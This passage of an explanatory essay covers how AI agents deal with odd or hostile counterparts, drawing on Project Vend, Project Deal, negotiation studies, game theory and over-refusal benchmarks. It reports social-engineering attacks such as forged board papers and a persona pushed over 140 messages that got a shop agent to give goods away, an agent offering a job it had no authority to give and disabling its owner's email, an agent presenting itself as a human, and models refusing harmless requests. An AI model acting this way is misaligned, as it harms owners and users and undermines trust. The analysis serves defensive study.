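Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports several changes for the second phase. Claudius moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to look up prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, and counts this among the most useful changes. A second agent, Seymour Cash, was added as chief executive.

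Weeks with a loss became rare. After Seymour arrived, Claudius gave about 80 percent fewer discounts and half as many free items, but Anthropic doubts that Seymour caused the improvement. Seymour refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many, and it tripled the number of refunds. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic thinks the two shared many blind spots. The employees had also grown tired of haggling, which may explain some of the improvement.

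During a vote on a name for the chief executive, someone convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg," and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir." Claudius announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected to run the business. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum.

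Another failure is more forgivable because it involved a law that most human shopkeepers wouldn't have known either. An engineer asked to agree in advance on the price of a large January delivery of onions, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts.

Anthropic then let outsiders test Claudius, which ran a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Reporter Joanna Stern described the result in a Journal article that To Vima republished. Claudius was strict when it had a handful of customers, but it became more lenient after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Another told it that it had broken a company rule, which he had invented, about disclosing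 someone's identity in the chat. He demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

The newer version, with Seymour in charge, turned down price cuts for a while. Then a journalist produced forged board papers suspending Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed them on, Seymour accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long message history may have made the agents lose track of their goals. They also said this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the public one.

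Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers for a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, so they should still be paid even if a customer talks Luna into giving away the stock.

### When the counterpart is another agent

Anthropic's employees eventually got bored with asking Claudius for discounts, but another agent might have kept asking. Staff sometimes found in the morning that Claudius and a second agent, Seymour, had been messaging all night, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence." Each message was a natural reply to the one before it, and neither agent had to stop because of fatigue or other commitments.

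Many systems implicitly depend on people's limits. A shop that can survive a few hagglers relies on haggling taking effort, and a support line relies on callers eventually hanging up. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, note that some systems assume a human is on the other side, and that this assumption is becoming less safe. The problem is smaller when one organization runs all the agents, or when the organizations involved have agreed on common rules. On the open internet, an agent may deal with an unknown counterpart under no shared authority, and that counterpart may not disclose what it is.

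An agent may describe itself as a person without planning to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. While arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, one agent apologized for a slow reply and said it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human online. A counterpart that used such details to tell people from software would have mistaken the agent for a person.

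In other respects, the agents' handling of harmless oddity was reassuring. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without human intervention after the start. One employee had told his agent to bargain as a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and the other agents simply discussed the price of a bike with it. Another agent had permission to buy itself a gift for under $5 and chose 19 ping-pong balls.

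The market also showed that a person can get a worse deal from an agent without noticing anything odd in its conduct. In parallel trials, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in place of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken bike sold for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair.

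*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how agents adjust to a partner. The study paired 800 agents into 400 teams and compared them with 764 people who had played the same game. Players looked for food at one of nine locations. Those with more food also had a higher risk of a predator attack, which caused a fixed loss. Each player first made 120 choices alone and then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, the team went to the midpoint of the two choices and shared the result equally. All the agents used Llama-3.3-70B, with instructions that made them cautious, neutral or bold.

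Both people and agents moved toward their partners' choices, so their average results looked alike. To see how they got there, the researchers estimated what predicted each player's next move. In outline,

$$\Delta x_t = \beta_1 (x_t - y_t) + \beta_2\, \Delta y_{t-1},$$

where $x_t$ is the player's location, $y_t$ the partner's, $\Delta x_t$ the player's move and $\Delta y_{t-1}$ the partner's previous move. A negative $\beta_1$ means that players close the gap between them. A negative $\beta_2$ means that when one player moves to meet the other, the other tends to move as well.

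| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the gap ($\beta_1$) | −0.371 | −0.076 |
| Answering the partner's move ($\beta_2$) | −0.147 | −0.016 |
| Weight on the partner's outcome | 0.34 | 0.21 |

The agents' $\beta_2$ was too small to distinguish from zero. Suppose one player wants location 7, and the more cautious player wants 3 but moves up to 4 as a gesture. A person at 7 tends to come down a little in return. An agent may move down because of the gap between the two positions, but the gesture has no detectable effect. The weight in the last row comes from a separate model of the choices, in which zero would mean ignoring the partner's result. In that model, 42 percent of the agents had a weight of zero or below.

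This lack of response might make an agent steadier with an erratic partner, because one strange move would hardly affect it. But someone who makes a concession and gets nothing back may take the agent for stubborn or hostile, and someone who acts oddly to learn how the agent reacts will learn little. These are guesses about teams of people and agents, because Okada and colleagues tested agents only with other agents. They also used a single model, and the agents' fixed personalities may have made them more rigid.

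In the other recent experiment, reported in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), two agents bargained over how to divide 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the basic version, one agent gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and the other gets the reverse. Giving each agent all of its favorite good yields 400 points in total. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but yields only 300, or 75 percent of the maximum.

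Each condition had 30 trials with each of two fairly small Llama models. In free conversation, the agents reached a deal about 93 to 97 percent of the time, after a correction for agreements that the scoring program had missed. With fixed message types for offers and acceptances, they always reached one. But the deals captured only about 75 to 84 percent of the possible value. Those from free conversation averaged about 75 to 76 percent, hardly better than an even split would have done in the basic version.

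The two models differed sharply in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you, because a lower bid can lose an item you would have been glad to buy, and a higher one can win it at a price above its value to you. One model's winning bid matched its true value in all 30 trials. The other's matched in only one, although its bids were usually close. The item still went to the right bidder every time, so checking only the outcome would not have revealed the difference. A company that replaces the model behind its agent could therefore change how the agent bids without telling its counterparts.

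In a third task, three agents tried to divide up five jobs and succeeded in just 1 of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao trace this partly to a flaw in their setup, so the result is poor evidence that agents can't manage three-way deals.

### Losing track of the owner and the stakes

In most of the failures, the agent takes each message at face value and loses track of whom it serves and how much is at stake. Shapira and colleagues similarly think that agents lack a reliable picture of whom they work for, who else their actions affect and what they owe each party, so the agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or forcefully. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's message as parts of one stream of text. The instructions can name the owner, but the model has no sure way to check who is writing.

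This explains both why Ash asked the wrong person for confirmation and why Claudius gave discounts. Each of Ash's replies made sense as an answer to the researcher's last message, but together they led it to disable its owner's email to protect a made-up password. One discount on a bag of chips costs Claudius almost nothing, but an agent that gives one to everybody who asks has lowered its prices. Imagining 1,000 people sending the same message, as Anthropic advises Claude to do, would have exposed the cost.

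The changes to the shop offer some support. Claudius did better once it could see what each item had cost and had to check prices before answering, which reminded it of what was at stake. This evidence is weak because the model also improved and the customers lost interest over the same period. Ash's dispute over the public post is better evidence because neither the model nor its tools changed. One message from the owner settled the dispute after more than an hour of argument had failed to.

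Project Deal also fits the explanation. Each agent had only $100 to spend and acted for one person, whose wishes were fixed in its instructions for the week. But Anthropic did not make the market especially adversarial, so the agents may have done well partly because few counterparts tried to trick them.

The refusals are harder to fit to this explanation. One agent recognized false signs of authority in more than a dozen versions of a request and rejected them all. In each refusal, the request resembled a familiar kind of attack or wrongdoing. An agent can refuse to forge an email without knowing whom it works for, because forging emails is wrong for almost anyone. But it needs to know who is asking before it hands over a list of messages, because the same request is fine from the owner and a breach of privacy from a stranger. The explanation therefore works best for requests that look ordinary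 and where the right response depends on who is asking.

Confusion about whom to serve does not explain every case. Nobody sent Claudius a message from Sarah, and Flux imagined a twin when it mistook who had written a message. Some differences may also come from the models. Doug and Mira, which asked their owner for guidance, used a different model from Ash, but the study was not designed to compare the two models. In the newsroom, a better model did not prevent the error, since the newer Claudius and Seymour both accepted the forged papers.

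Even an agent that considers whom it serves can lack a good way to find out. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, from his own address, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. They then messaged the owner's Discord account to ask whether it was genuine and treated the reply as proof, although an impostor controlling the account would have sent the same reply. They also took each other's agreement as reassurance, even though both were relying on the same Discord account. An owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to convince them.

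## What should an agent do before it knows the reason for an odd action?

Doug and Mira had to answer the man who claimed to be their owner, and they had no reliable way to check his claim. An agent in that position can still estimate how likely each possible reason is, work out how bad a mistake would be, and choose an action that would have a tolerable result whichever reason is true.

### How much oddness reveals

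Suppose an agent handles 10,000 interactions, 100 of them with someone hostile. Half of the hostile interactions look odd, and so do 2 percent of the 9,900 benign ones. These are invented figures, as are the costs further on. They give 50 odd interactions that are hostile and 198 that are benign, so

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{odd}) = \frac{50}{50+198} \approx 20\%.$$

About four in five odd interactions in this example are harmless because benign people outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1, even though a hostile person is 25 times as likely to act oddly. The other 50 hostile interactions look ordinary, so an agent that checked only odd interactions would miss all of them.

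The factor of 25 is an average over all odd-looking behavior. A thief may be no more likely than anyone else to stand still on a crossing, so that behavior should leave the chance of hostility near 1 percent. An urgent message that claims to come from the owner and asks for a password is much more typical of thieves, so the chance there could be well above 20 percent.

### A slip or a signal

Game theorists have mostly asked something else about unexpected moves, which is whether the player made them by accident or on purpose. Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, treated them as accidents, as if a player's hand had trembled and picked the wrong action. In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, each player's policy is still a best response when the others occasionally slip. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 2*, of a game theory course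 at MIT, writes the condition as

$$\sigma_i \in \arg\max_{\sigma_i'} \; u_i(\sigma_i', \sigma_{-i}^m) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every } m.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is player $i$'s policy and $u_i$ is that player's expected reward. Each $\sigma^m$ is a version of everyone's policies in which slips give every action some chance of happening, and the slips become rarer as $m$ grows. On this view, an odd move is no evidence about what comes next, so the agent should keep expecting sensible play.

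The condition is weaker than a deployed agent needs, because a policy passes if it is still the best choice when slips are rare enough. In the crosswalk game, "the car always goes and the pedestrian always waits" passes. But with that game's payoffs, the car does better by yielding if pedestrians step out more than one time in 101, so an engineer has to know how often people actually slip.

Kohlberg and Mertens took the opposite approach in 1986, called forward induction. A player who sees an odd move looks for a sensible plan that would explain it, and expects the other player to carry out the rest of that plan. Wolitzky's lecture has a small example, retold here with names. Ann can take a sure 2 points, which gives Bob 5, or enter a second stage. In that stage, she chooses up or down, and Bob chooses left or right without seeing her choice. Each pair in the table lists Ann's points first.

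| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann takes the sure points** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Ann enters and goes up** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann enters and goes down** | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Bob expects Ann to take the sure 2 points, but she enters. If he thinks she slipped, he can still expect her to go down, so he goes right. If he thinks she meant it, he reasons that nobody gives up 2 points to play for 1 and that she must be after the 4, so he goes left.

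Both ways of playing are consistent, and Bob has to bet on one. If $s$ is the chance that Ann goes up, left earns him $s$ on average and right earns him $4(1-s)$. He should therefore go left only if $s$ is above 80 percent, and a plausible story about what she meant is not enough to justify that much confidence.

According to Wolitzky, a player can go on expecting others to act rationally if their odd moves are mistakes, but forward induction fits better if the moves are deliberate attempts to influence the other player. One useful clue for an agent is how much the move hurts whoever made it. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, from 1978, assumes that people try harder to avoid worse mistakes, so more harmful slips are much rarer than less harmful ones. Wolitzky doubts that they are infinitely rarer, as Myerson's definition requires, but an agent needs only the weaker assumption. A customer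 who orders 11 of something instead of 1 has probably slipped, while the journalist who sent Claudius more than 140 messages about its being a Soviet vending machine was acting deliberately.

Repetition is another clue, because slips can share a cause. Suppose sober drivers drift out of their lane on 1 percent of blocks, while one driver in 1,000 is drunk and drifts on half of them. The chance that a driver is drunk is about 5 percent after one drift and about 71 percent after drifts on two blocks in a row. A self-driving car can therefore treat one drift as a slip at fairly low risk, but it should leave the driver more room after a second.

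Forward induction can also lead an agent to read far too much into a move. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a player may publicly burn some money before a game. Burning it makes sense only if she expects her favorite outcome, so her partner should give way if she burns it. But then burning money would guarantee her a good result. If she doesn't burn it, she must expect an even better one, so her partner should give way then too. She gets her favorite outcome without burning anything. Wolitzky calls the argument slick and notes that it depends on the order in which the players rule out bad strategies. An agent that reasoned like this about people would find demands in ordinary behavior.

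Bob can interpret Ann's move only because he knows her payoffs. An agent that doesn't know what a person wants may do better to read the act literally, as Off-Belief Learning does with hints. It may also not need to settle on an interpretation. A car should stay stopped for the woman on the crossing whether she is confused, playing, or protecting a child behind the bumper. The reason matters only when different reasons call for different actions, and it matters more when the wrong action would do more harm.

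### From a probability to a choice

Let $q$ be the chance that the other side is hostile. Continuing costs $L$ if they are, and refusing costs $c$ if they aren't. Assume that being right costs nothing. On average, continuing costs $qL$ and refusing costs $(1-q)c$, so the agent should refuse when

$$q > \frac{c}{L+c}.$$

With $L = 100$ and $c = 10$, the threshold is about 9 percent. An agent that estimates a 20 percent chance of hostility should refuse, even though it will turn away four harmless people for every hostile one.

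That changes if the agent can ask a question. Say that asking costs 2, exposes 90 percent of hostile people and never misjudges a harmless one. The agent asks, then continues unless the answer exposes the person. These are the average costs at $q = 20\%$:

| | If hostility costs 100 | If hostility costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Continue** | 20 | 2 |
| **Refuse** | 8 | 8 |
| **Ask** | 4 | 2.2 |

When hostility causes a loss of 100, asking has the lowest expected loss for any $q$ between about 2 and 40 percent. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for refusing from 9 percent to 40. The agent can then serve most of the people it would otherwise have turned away, though they have to answer a question first.

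This result depends on how well the question exposes hostile people. If it exposes fewer than 70 percent of them, refusing leads to a smaller average loss at these figures. Doug and Mira's question to the owner's Discord account would have exposed none of the impostors who controlled that account. Asking such a question would lead to an average loss of 22, more than continuing without asking, because asking adds to the loss and gives the agent no useful information. A question that works well now may also stop working once people learn what to say.

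When hostility would cause a loss of only 10, continuing has a slightly lower expected loss than asking and a much lower one than refusing. Whatever the person's motives, an agent can often keep the loss this low by choosing an action it can undo. It can move an email to a trash folder instead of deleting it, or approve a refund and hold the payment for a day.

An action can be undone only if somebody notices the problem in time. If somebody does so in only half of the hostile cases, and the rest lead to the full loss of 100, the average loss in hostile cases is 55 rather than 10. The expected loss from continuing is then 11, which is more than the loss from refusing. The estimate also has to include the losses from everyone else who will make the same request, as with Claudius's discounts.

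### Six responses, from mild to drastic

The same arithmetic covers more than three options. If response $r$ costs $k_r$ whoever the other side is, leaves a loss of $L_r$ if they are hostile and costs a further $c_r$ if they are harmless, its average cost is

$$C(r) = k_r + q L_r + (1-q)c_r.$$

A response that is harder on harmless people is worth using only if it prevents more of the possible loss. The table lists six common responses, roughly from the gentlest and least protective to the harshest and most protective. The best choice is further down the table when hostility is more likely or would do more damage.

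| Response | When to use it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Carry on** | Even a hostile person could do little harm | Small losses add up without anyone noticing |
| **Ask** | The answer could change what the agent does, and there is time to wait for it | The person answering can lie convincingly |
| **Take a reversible step** | Waiting is costly, and the agent can undo what it does | Nobody notices the problem until it is too late |
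| **Limit exposure** | The oddity continues and its reason is still unclear | People stay under the limit but keep coming back |
| **Escalate** | The possible loss is large, and someone who knows more can answer in time | The helpers are overloaded, or know no more than the agent does |
| **Withdraw** | The possible loss is intolerable and nothing milder would prevent it | Stopping or leaving does harm of its own |

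The agents in Project Deal were right to carry on when a counterpart bargained like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, because only the price of a bike was at stake. KataGo also carried on while its opponent slowly surrounded its stones. No single move looked dangerous, so an agent that judges each odd act separately can miss the danger of the whole series. It should keep a running total of what it could lose, and it shouldn't estimate that total using only the judgment that found each step harmless.

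It's best to ask whoever would bear the loss, such as Ash's owner, through a channel the requester doesn't control. A self-driving car usually can't ask a pedestrian anything, so it should start with a reversible step, such as slowing down.

Limits work even if the agent never learns the reason for an odd action, as Waymo's two-block suspension did. But a per-person limit does little against someone with 100 accounts, so an agent that handles money also needs a limit on its total losses.

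Escalation helps only if the helper has information or authority that the agent lacks, as a person with the owner's phone number does. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and saw the same forged board papers, so its approval added little. Helpers also have to be free to answer, and Waymo's helpers were not during the December power cut.

Withdrawing can cause harm even when it seems cautious. For example, a car that stops in an intersection can block an ambulance. Refusing can also hurt an owner who really has lost access to his accounts, because he needs his agents' help just when they have reason to distrust him.

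An agent shouldn't work through these responses one at a time when the danger is immediate. If a man jumps in front of a car, the agent driving it has to brake hard at once and can leave the other responses for later. The agent should also return to normal service once the concern has passed, such as when the man laughs and walks off or the owner confirms the request by phone, because otherwise one odd minute can spoil the rest of the interaction.

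### How far to adapt to an odd opponent

In a competitive game, an agent can also benefit from an opponent's odd behavior. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, played for a dollar a round, has chosen rock ten times in a row. Someone choosing at random would do that once in about 59,000 attempts. If the agent assumes the opponent has a fixed habit, and started with no idea what it was, a standard estimate puts the chance of another rock at 11 in 13, or about 85 percent, so the agent should play paper.

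But the ten rocks may be bait. An opponent who expects paper can switch to scissors and win a dollar every round until the agent catches on. The safe policy is to choose each option at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average whether the rocks are bait or a habit.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response. Their example is a new version of a familiar poker program, which might play 75 percent of its hands as before and the rest in some unknown way. The agent plans for an opponent who follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most:

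$$\max_{\sigma}\Big[\,p\,u(\sigma, \sigma_{\text{fix}}) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma'} u(\sigma, \sigma')\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the agent's policy, $u$ its average winnings and $\sigma_{\text{fix}}$ the model of the opponent. At $p = 0$ the solution is perfect play, and at $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. If the model is "always plays rock," the formula has only three different solutions, apart from ties at the boundaries:

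| Trust in the model ($p$) | What the agent plays | Average winnings if the rocks continue | Worst average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each option a third of the time | $0 | $0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 67 cents | 33 cents |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | $1 | $1 |

The middle row is a good tradeoff. It offers two thirds of the possible benefit for a third of the risk, and the agent can identify it without knowing $p$ precisely.

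The trade-off can be much better in poker. Johanson and colleagues tested counter-strategies in two-player Texas Hold'em, measuring winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. One opponent was a failed experiment called A60, which was so weak that a best response to it won 2,170 a hand, nearly three times what a player loses by folding every hand. But that best response lost to all seven other programs and averaged −142 over the eight. A restricted response won only 582 from A60 but averaged +78 over the eight. A program that played close to perfectly averaged +56 and won only 93 from A60.

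All six best responses that the researchers had built for other opponents also lost to A60, a very weak player. A strategy tuned to one odd opponent may therefore do worse against the next than an untuned strategy would. This matters for an agent that meets many strangers, because it will soon meet another odd one.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a way to choose $p$ from the evidence and then check the result. The agent counts how often its opponent takes each type of action, and treats a habit as real only when even a cautious estimate differs from perfect play by a set margin. It then works out counter-strategies at several values of $p$, calculates exactly how much a best-responding opponent could win against each, and plays only those that keep this amount within a fixed limit.

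With this check, a wrong guess about the opponent can lead the agent to a useless counter-strategy, but never to one that risks more than the budget. An alternative that used the same estimates but simply mixed a best response into safe play risked 13.6 times the budget. The check requires searching the whole game, which Li and Huang could do because they used small games such as Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker. In short matches of the largest game they tried, the agent often saw too few hands to confirm any habit.

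While an agent waits for more evidence, an opponent that learns can get better at predicting it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) tests a program that takes over at round 101 of recorded rock-paper-scissors matches between 21 people and a bot. The bot counts how often its opponent repeats a move or switches in a particular direction, so each round the program spends trying a strategy helps the bot predict the program's moves. At one setting, the first trial took 2 rounds with a small testing budget and 32 with a larger one, so the more careful test also gave the bot more time to learn.

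Safe exploitation takes a stricter line on risk: the agent may gamble only what the opponent has already given away. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, worked out when this is possible. In the account by Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, the agent keeps a running budget $k$, which starts at zero. In a simple game where both players choose at once, the budget changes after each round by

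$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v,$$

where $u(\sigma_t, a_t)$ is what the agent's policy earns on average against the opponent's actual move and $v$ is what perfect play guarantees. Using the average keeps lucky wins out of the budget. The agent may switch to a best response only when that response's exploitability is no more than $k$.

An opponent who plays rock ten times adds nothing to this budget. An agent that plays each option a third of the time earns zero on average against any strategy, including always rock, so the opponent hasn't given anything away. Jeary and Turrini call a strategy a gift only if it does worse than the best response to some equilibrium policy, and in rock-paper-scissors no strategy does. Under this rule, the agent would have to keep playing at random no matter how many times the opponent played rock.

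Suppose the game also has a fourth option, "forfeit," which loses a dollar to each of the other three. If the opponent forfeits once, the budget rises to $1 and the agent can afford one round of always playing paper. If the opponent plays rock again, the budget rises to $2. If the opponent was setting a trap and plays scissors, the budget falls to zero and the agent returns to random play. The agent has then lost the dollar the opponent gave it, but its total is still no lower than the zero that perfect play guarantees.

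Ten rocks are strong evidence of a habit, so refusing to act on them seems too strict for a dollar game. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) lets the agent risk slightly more than it has won from the opponent. The agent's budget also rises and falls with results, but it gets an allowance of $\beta/t$ in round $t$, where $\beta$ is the most that the agent could lose in a round. If that is a dollar, the allowances add up to about $7.50 over 1,000 rounds, or less than a cent a round. The total has no upper limit, but the average keeps shrinking as play goes on.

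They added this budget to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponents. Fifteen scored significantly better with it and none significantly worse. The five programs that had lost overall without the budget all came out ahead with it. In the original tournament, a player that chose at random, which is perfectly safe play in this game, came 20th out of 25, so safe play has a real disadvantage when most opponents have weaknesses.

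These methods mostly assume a zero-sum game, but a driver and a pedestrian both want to avoid a crash. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to other games by assuming that each co-player usually pursues their own interests but, with a small probability, does whatever is worst for the agent. This fits city traffic fairly well. Shared interests like these are also why exploiting odd behavior is usually the wrong aim outside games. A shop agent could use the methods above to profit from a confused customer who is willing to overpay, but its owner should want it to point out the mistake.

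### When nobody knows the odds

The main objection is that a deployed agent doesn't know these numbers. If one interaction in 1,000 is hostile, instead of one in 100, the chance that an odd one is hostile falls from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If one in ten is hostile, it rises to 74 percent. The best response could then be anything from asking to refusing outright. Even these figures depend on knowing how often harmless people act oddly. The agent may know that by now for duck chases, but not for the next kind of odd behavior. Hostile people also adapt to the agent's rules, so a rate measured last month may be wrong now because the agent acted on it.

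Records are of limited use when an agent refuses every odd request. The agent never finds out which requests were harmless, so its estimate of how often they are harmful can stay wrong indefinitely. If it asks questions or takes reversible steps instead, some of those interactions continue, and the owner can see how they end. This is a reason to prefer these responses slightly more than their immediate drawbacks suggest.

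An agent can avoid much of the problem by having a safe default, which is an action it takes when it cannot interpret a situation, chosen because the worst outcome is tolerable. In the example where hostility causes a loss of 100, continuing can lead to a loss of 100, refusing can lead to a loss of 10, and asking leads to an average loss of 12 when the person is hostile. If the developers decide in advance that any loss up to 15 is acceptable, both refusing and asking qualify. Asking is better because the loss with a harmless person is 2 instead of 10, and the developers can choose it without estimating how many people are hostile.

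The developers still need to know how much could be lost. In a game they can calculate this from the rules, as McCracken and Bowling do for rock-paper-scissors. Elsewhere they can often set the limit themselves. In Project Deal, the $100 budget capped what an agent could lose in cash, however strange its counterparts were. Similarly, an agent that can read email but can't delete it doesn't need to know why a stranger wants a message deleted, because it can't delete the message anyway.

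Physical danger is harder to limit, and no single default is safe everywhere. Stopping is usually tolerable on a quiet street but may be very dangerous in a freeway lane or on a railroad crossing. A self-driving car therefore needs different defaults for different places, and it has to recognize where it is even when it can't tell what the people around it are doing. Recognizing a location is easier than reading people's motives because roads and tracks don't move, though Waymo's cars still drove into closed freeway lanes.

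## When does caution become paranoia, and what does it cost?

A safe default limits what a hostile person can do, but it burdens harmless people each time the agent uses it on them. An agent is over-suspicious when it treats harmless oddity as hostile and so refuses, accuses, delays or reports someone who meant no harm. The agent that put Ash on its list of "arrests" was over-suspicious, and a car that won't move because someone is chatting at the curb is too. An agent can think there is a 20 percent chance that someone is hostile and still treat that person well, so a high estimate of danger isn't over-suspicion by itself.

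Some caution barely inconveniences the other party. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns early, for instance by asking what a requested file or program is for before starting work. An honest user can answer in a sentence. In tests of security-related coding, the same model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more harmless ones, and those users got no help. Questions can also become a burden if the agent asks for a justification at every step.

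### How one mistake starts a feud

Too much suspicion can also make a harmless person behave worse. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists what each choice earns the player who makes it.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
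| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, defecting always earns more. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each has to consider how the other will react, and cooperating can earn more overall. Tit-for-tat, a famous policy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes always cooperate, and each earns 3 points a round.

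Suppose Ann defects by accident in round 10. In round 11, Bob copies her and defects, while Ann cooperates because Bob cooperated in round 10. In round 12, Ann defects because Bob just did, and Bob goes back to cooperating. They keep taking turns, each earning 5 and 0 alternately, for an average of 2.5 per round. Both are following a rule that seems fair, and neither can end the cycle without breaking that rule.

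Only another mistake changes the pattern. It is equally likely to restore peace or to leave both players defecting every round for 1 point each. In a long game, mistakes spread play evenly over the four combinations of moves, so each player's average is

$$\frac{3 + 0 + 5 + 1}{4} = 2.25.$$

When two tit-for-tat players sometimes make mistakes, their long-run average result is the same as if they had tossed coins. The error rate doesn't change this average, because rarer mistakes start fewer feuds but also end fewer. If each player slips in one round out of 100, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds, and the feud then lasts about another 50. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that even arbitrarily low levels of noise make tit-for-tat's results drastically worse.

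The result is the same if Ann cooperates and Bob misreads it as a defection. An over-suspicious agent starts a feud in this way. For example, a customer asks an odd but harmless question, and the agent mistakes it for an attack and refuses. The customer tries again with a made-up excuse, which looks more like an attack than the original question did.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. A generous tit-for-tat player cooperates after the other player cooperates, but after a defection it also cooperates with probability $g$. A larger $g$ ends feuds sooner, but if $g$ is too large, the other player can profit by defecting on purpose.

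The generous player reacts only to the last move, so there are just two ways to exploit it that need checking. Someone who always defects earns 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise. This is no better than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as

$$5g + 1(1-g) \le 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad g \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Someone who alternates does better. Defecting right after a cooperative move earns a certain 5, and cooperating in the next round earns 3 if the generous player forgives and 0 if not. Steady cooperation earns 6 over the same two rounds, so alternating doesn't pay as long as

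$$5 + 3g \le 6, \quad \text{that is,} \quad g \le \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The agent can therefore forgive up to one defection in three without giving anyone a reason to exploit it. The textbook Frozen Evolution puts the rate for generous tit-for-tat at 30 percent, citing 1992 work by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund. When both players forgive a third of the time, a mistake leads to two acts of retaliation on average instead of an open-ended feud. If each player slips once per 100 rounds, they average about 2.97 points a round. The forgiveness has to be random, because an opponent who knew which defection would go unpunished could save it for when it would gain the most.

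The limit of one in three depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation were worth 2.6 points instead of 3, the limit would fall to one in 13, and at 2.5 points it would be zero. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), which studied a version where the players take turns, likewise found that others can exploit forgiveness when cooperation isn't valuable enough. Forgiveness also fails in a population that exploiters dominate. Against someone who always defects, a player who forgives a third of the time averages 0.67 points, compared with 1 for strict tit-for-tat, and the defector's average rises from 1 to 2.33.

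*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes a more forgiving rule, win-stay, lose-shift, which displaces generous tit-for-tat in simulations of evolution. A player using it repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. Two players who use it recover from a slip after a single round of mutual defection. But against a constant defector, it cooperates every other round, so the defector averages 3 points per round, the same as an honest partner would earn.

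All of this assumes that the players keep meeting and that one bad round does limited damage. Someone who attacks once and disappears never faces retaliation, and no agent should approve a third of the suspicious requests to empty a bank account.

The idea that suspicion should fade does carry over to returning users. OpenAI has trained its model GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of risky requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If such a flag is a mistake and never expires, the user is stuck in the position of Ann after her slip. Letting the flag lapse after a period of ordinary use would be generous, and the risk would be fairly low if the flag can be restored.

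### How often models refuse harmless requests

Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. OR-Bench, released in 2024, includes a harder subset of more than 1,300 prompts, and FalseReject added another set in 2025.

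Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models each of these prompts once. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each model refused.

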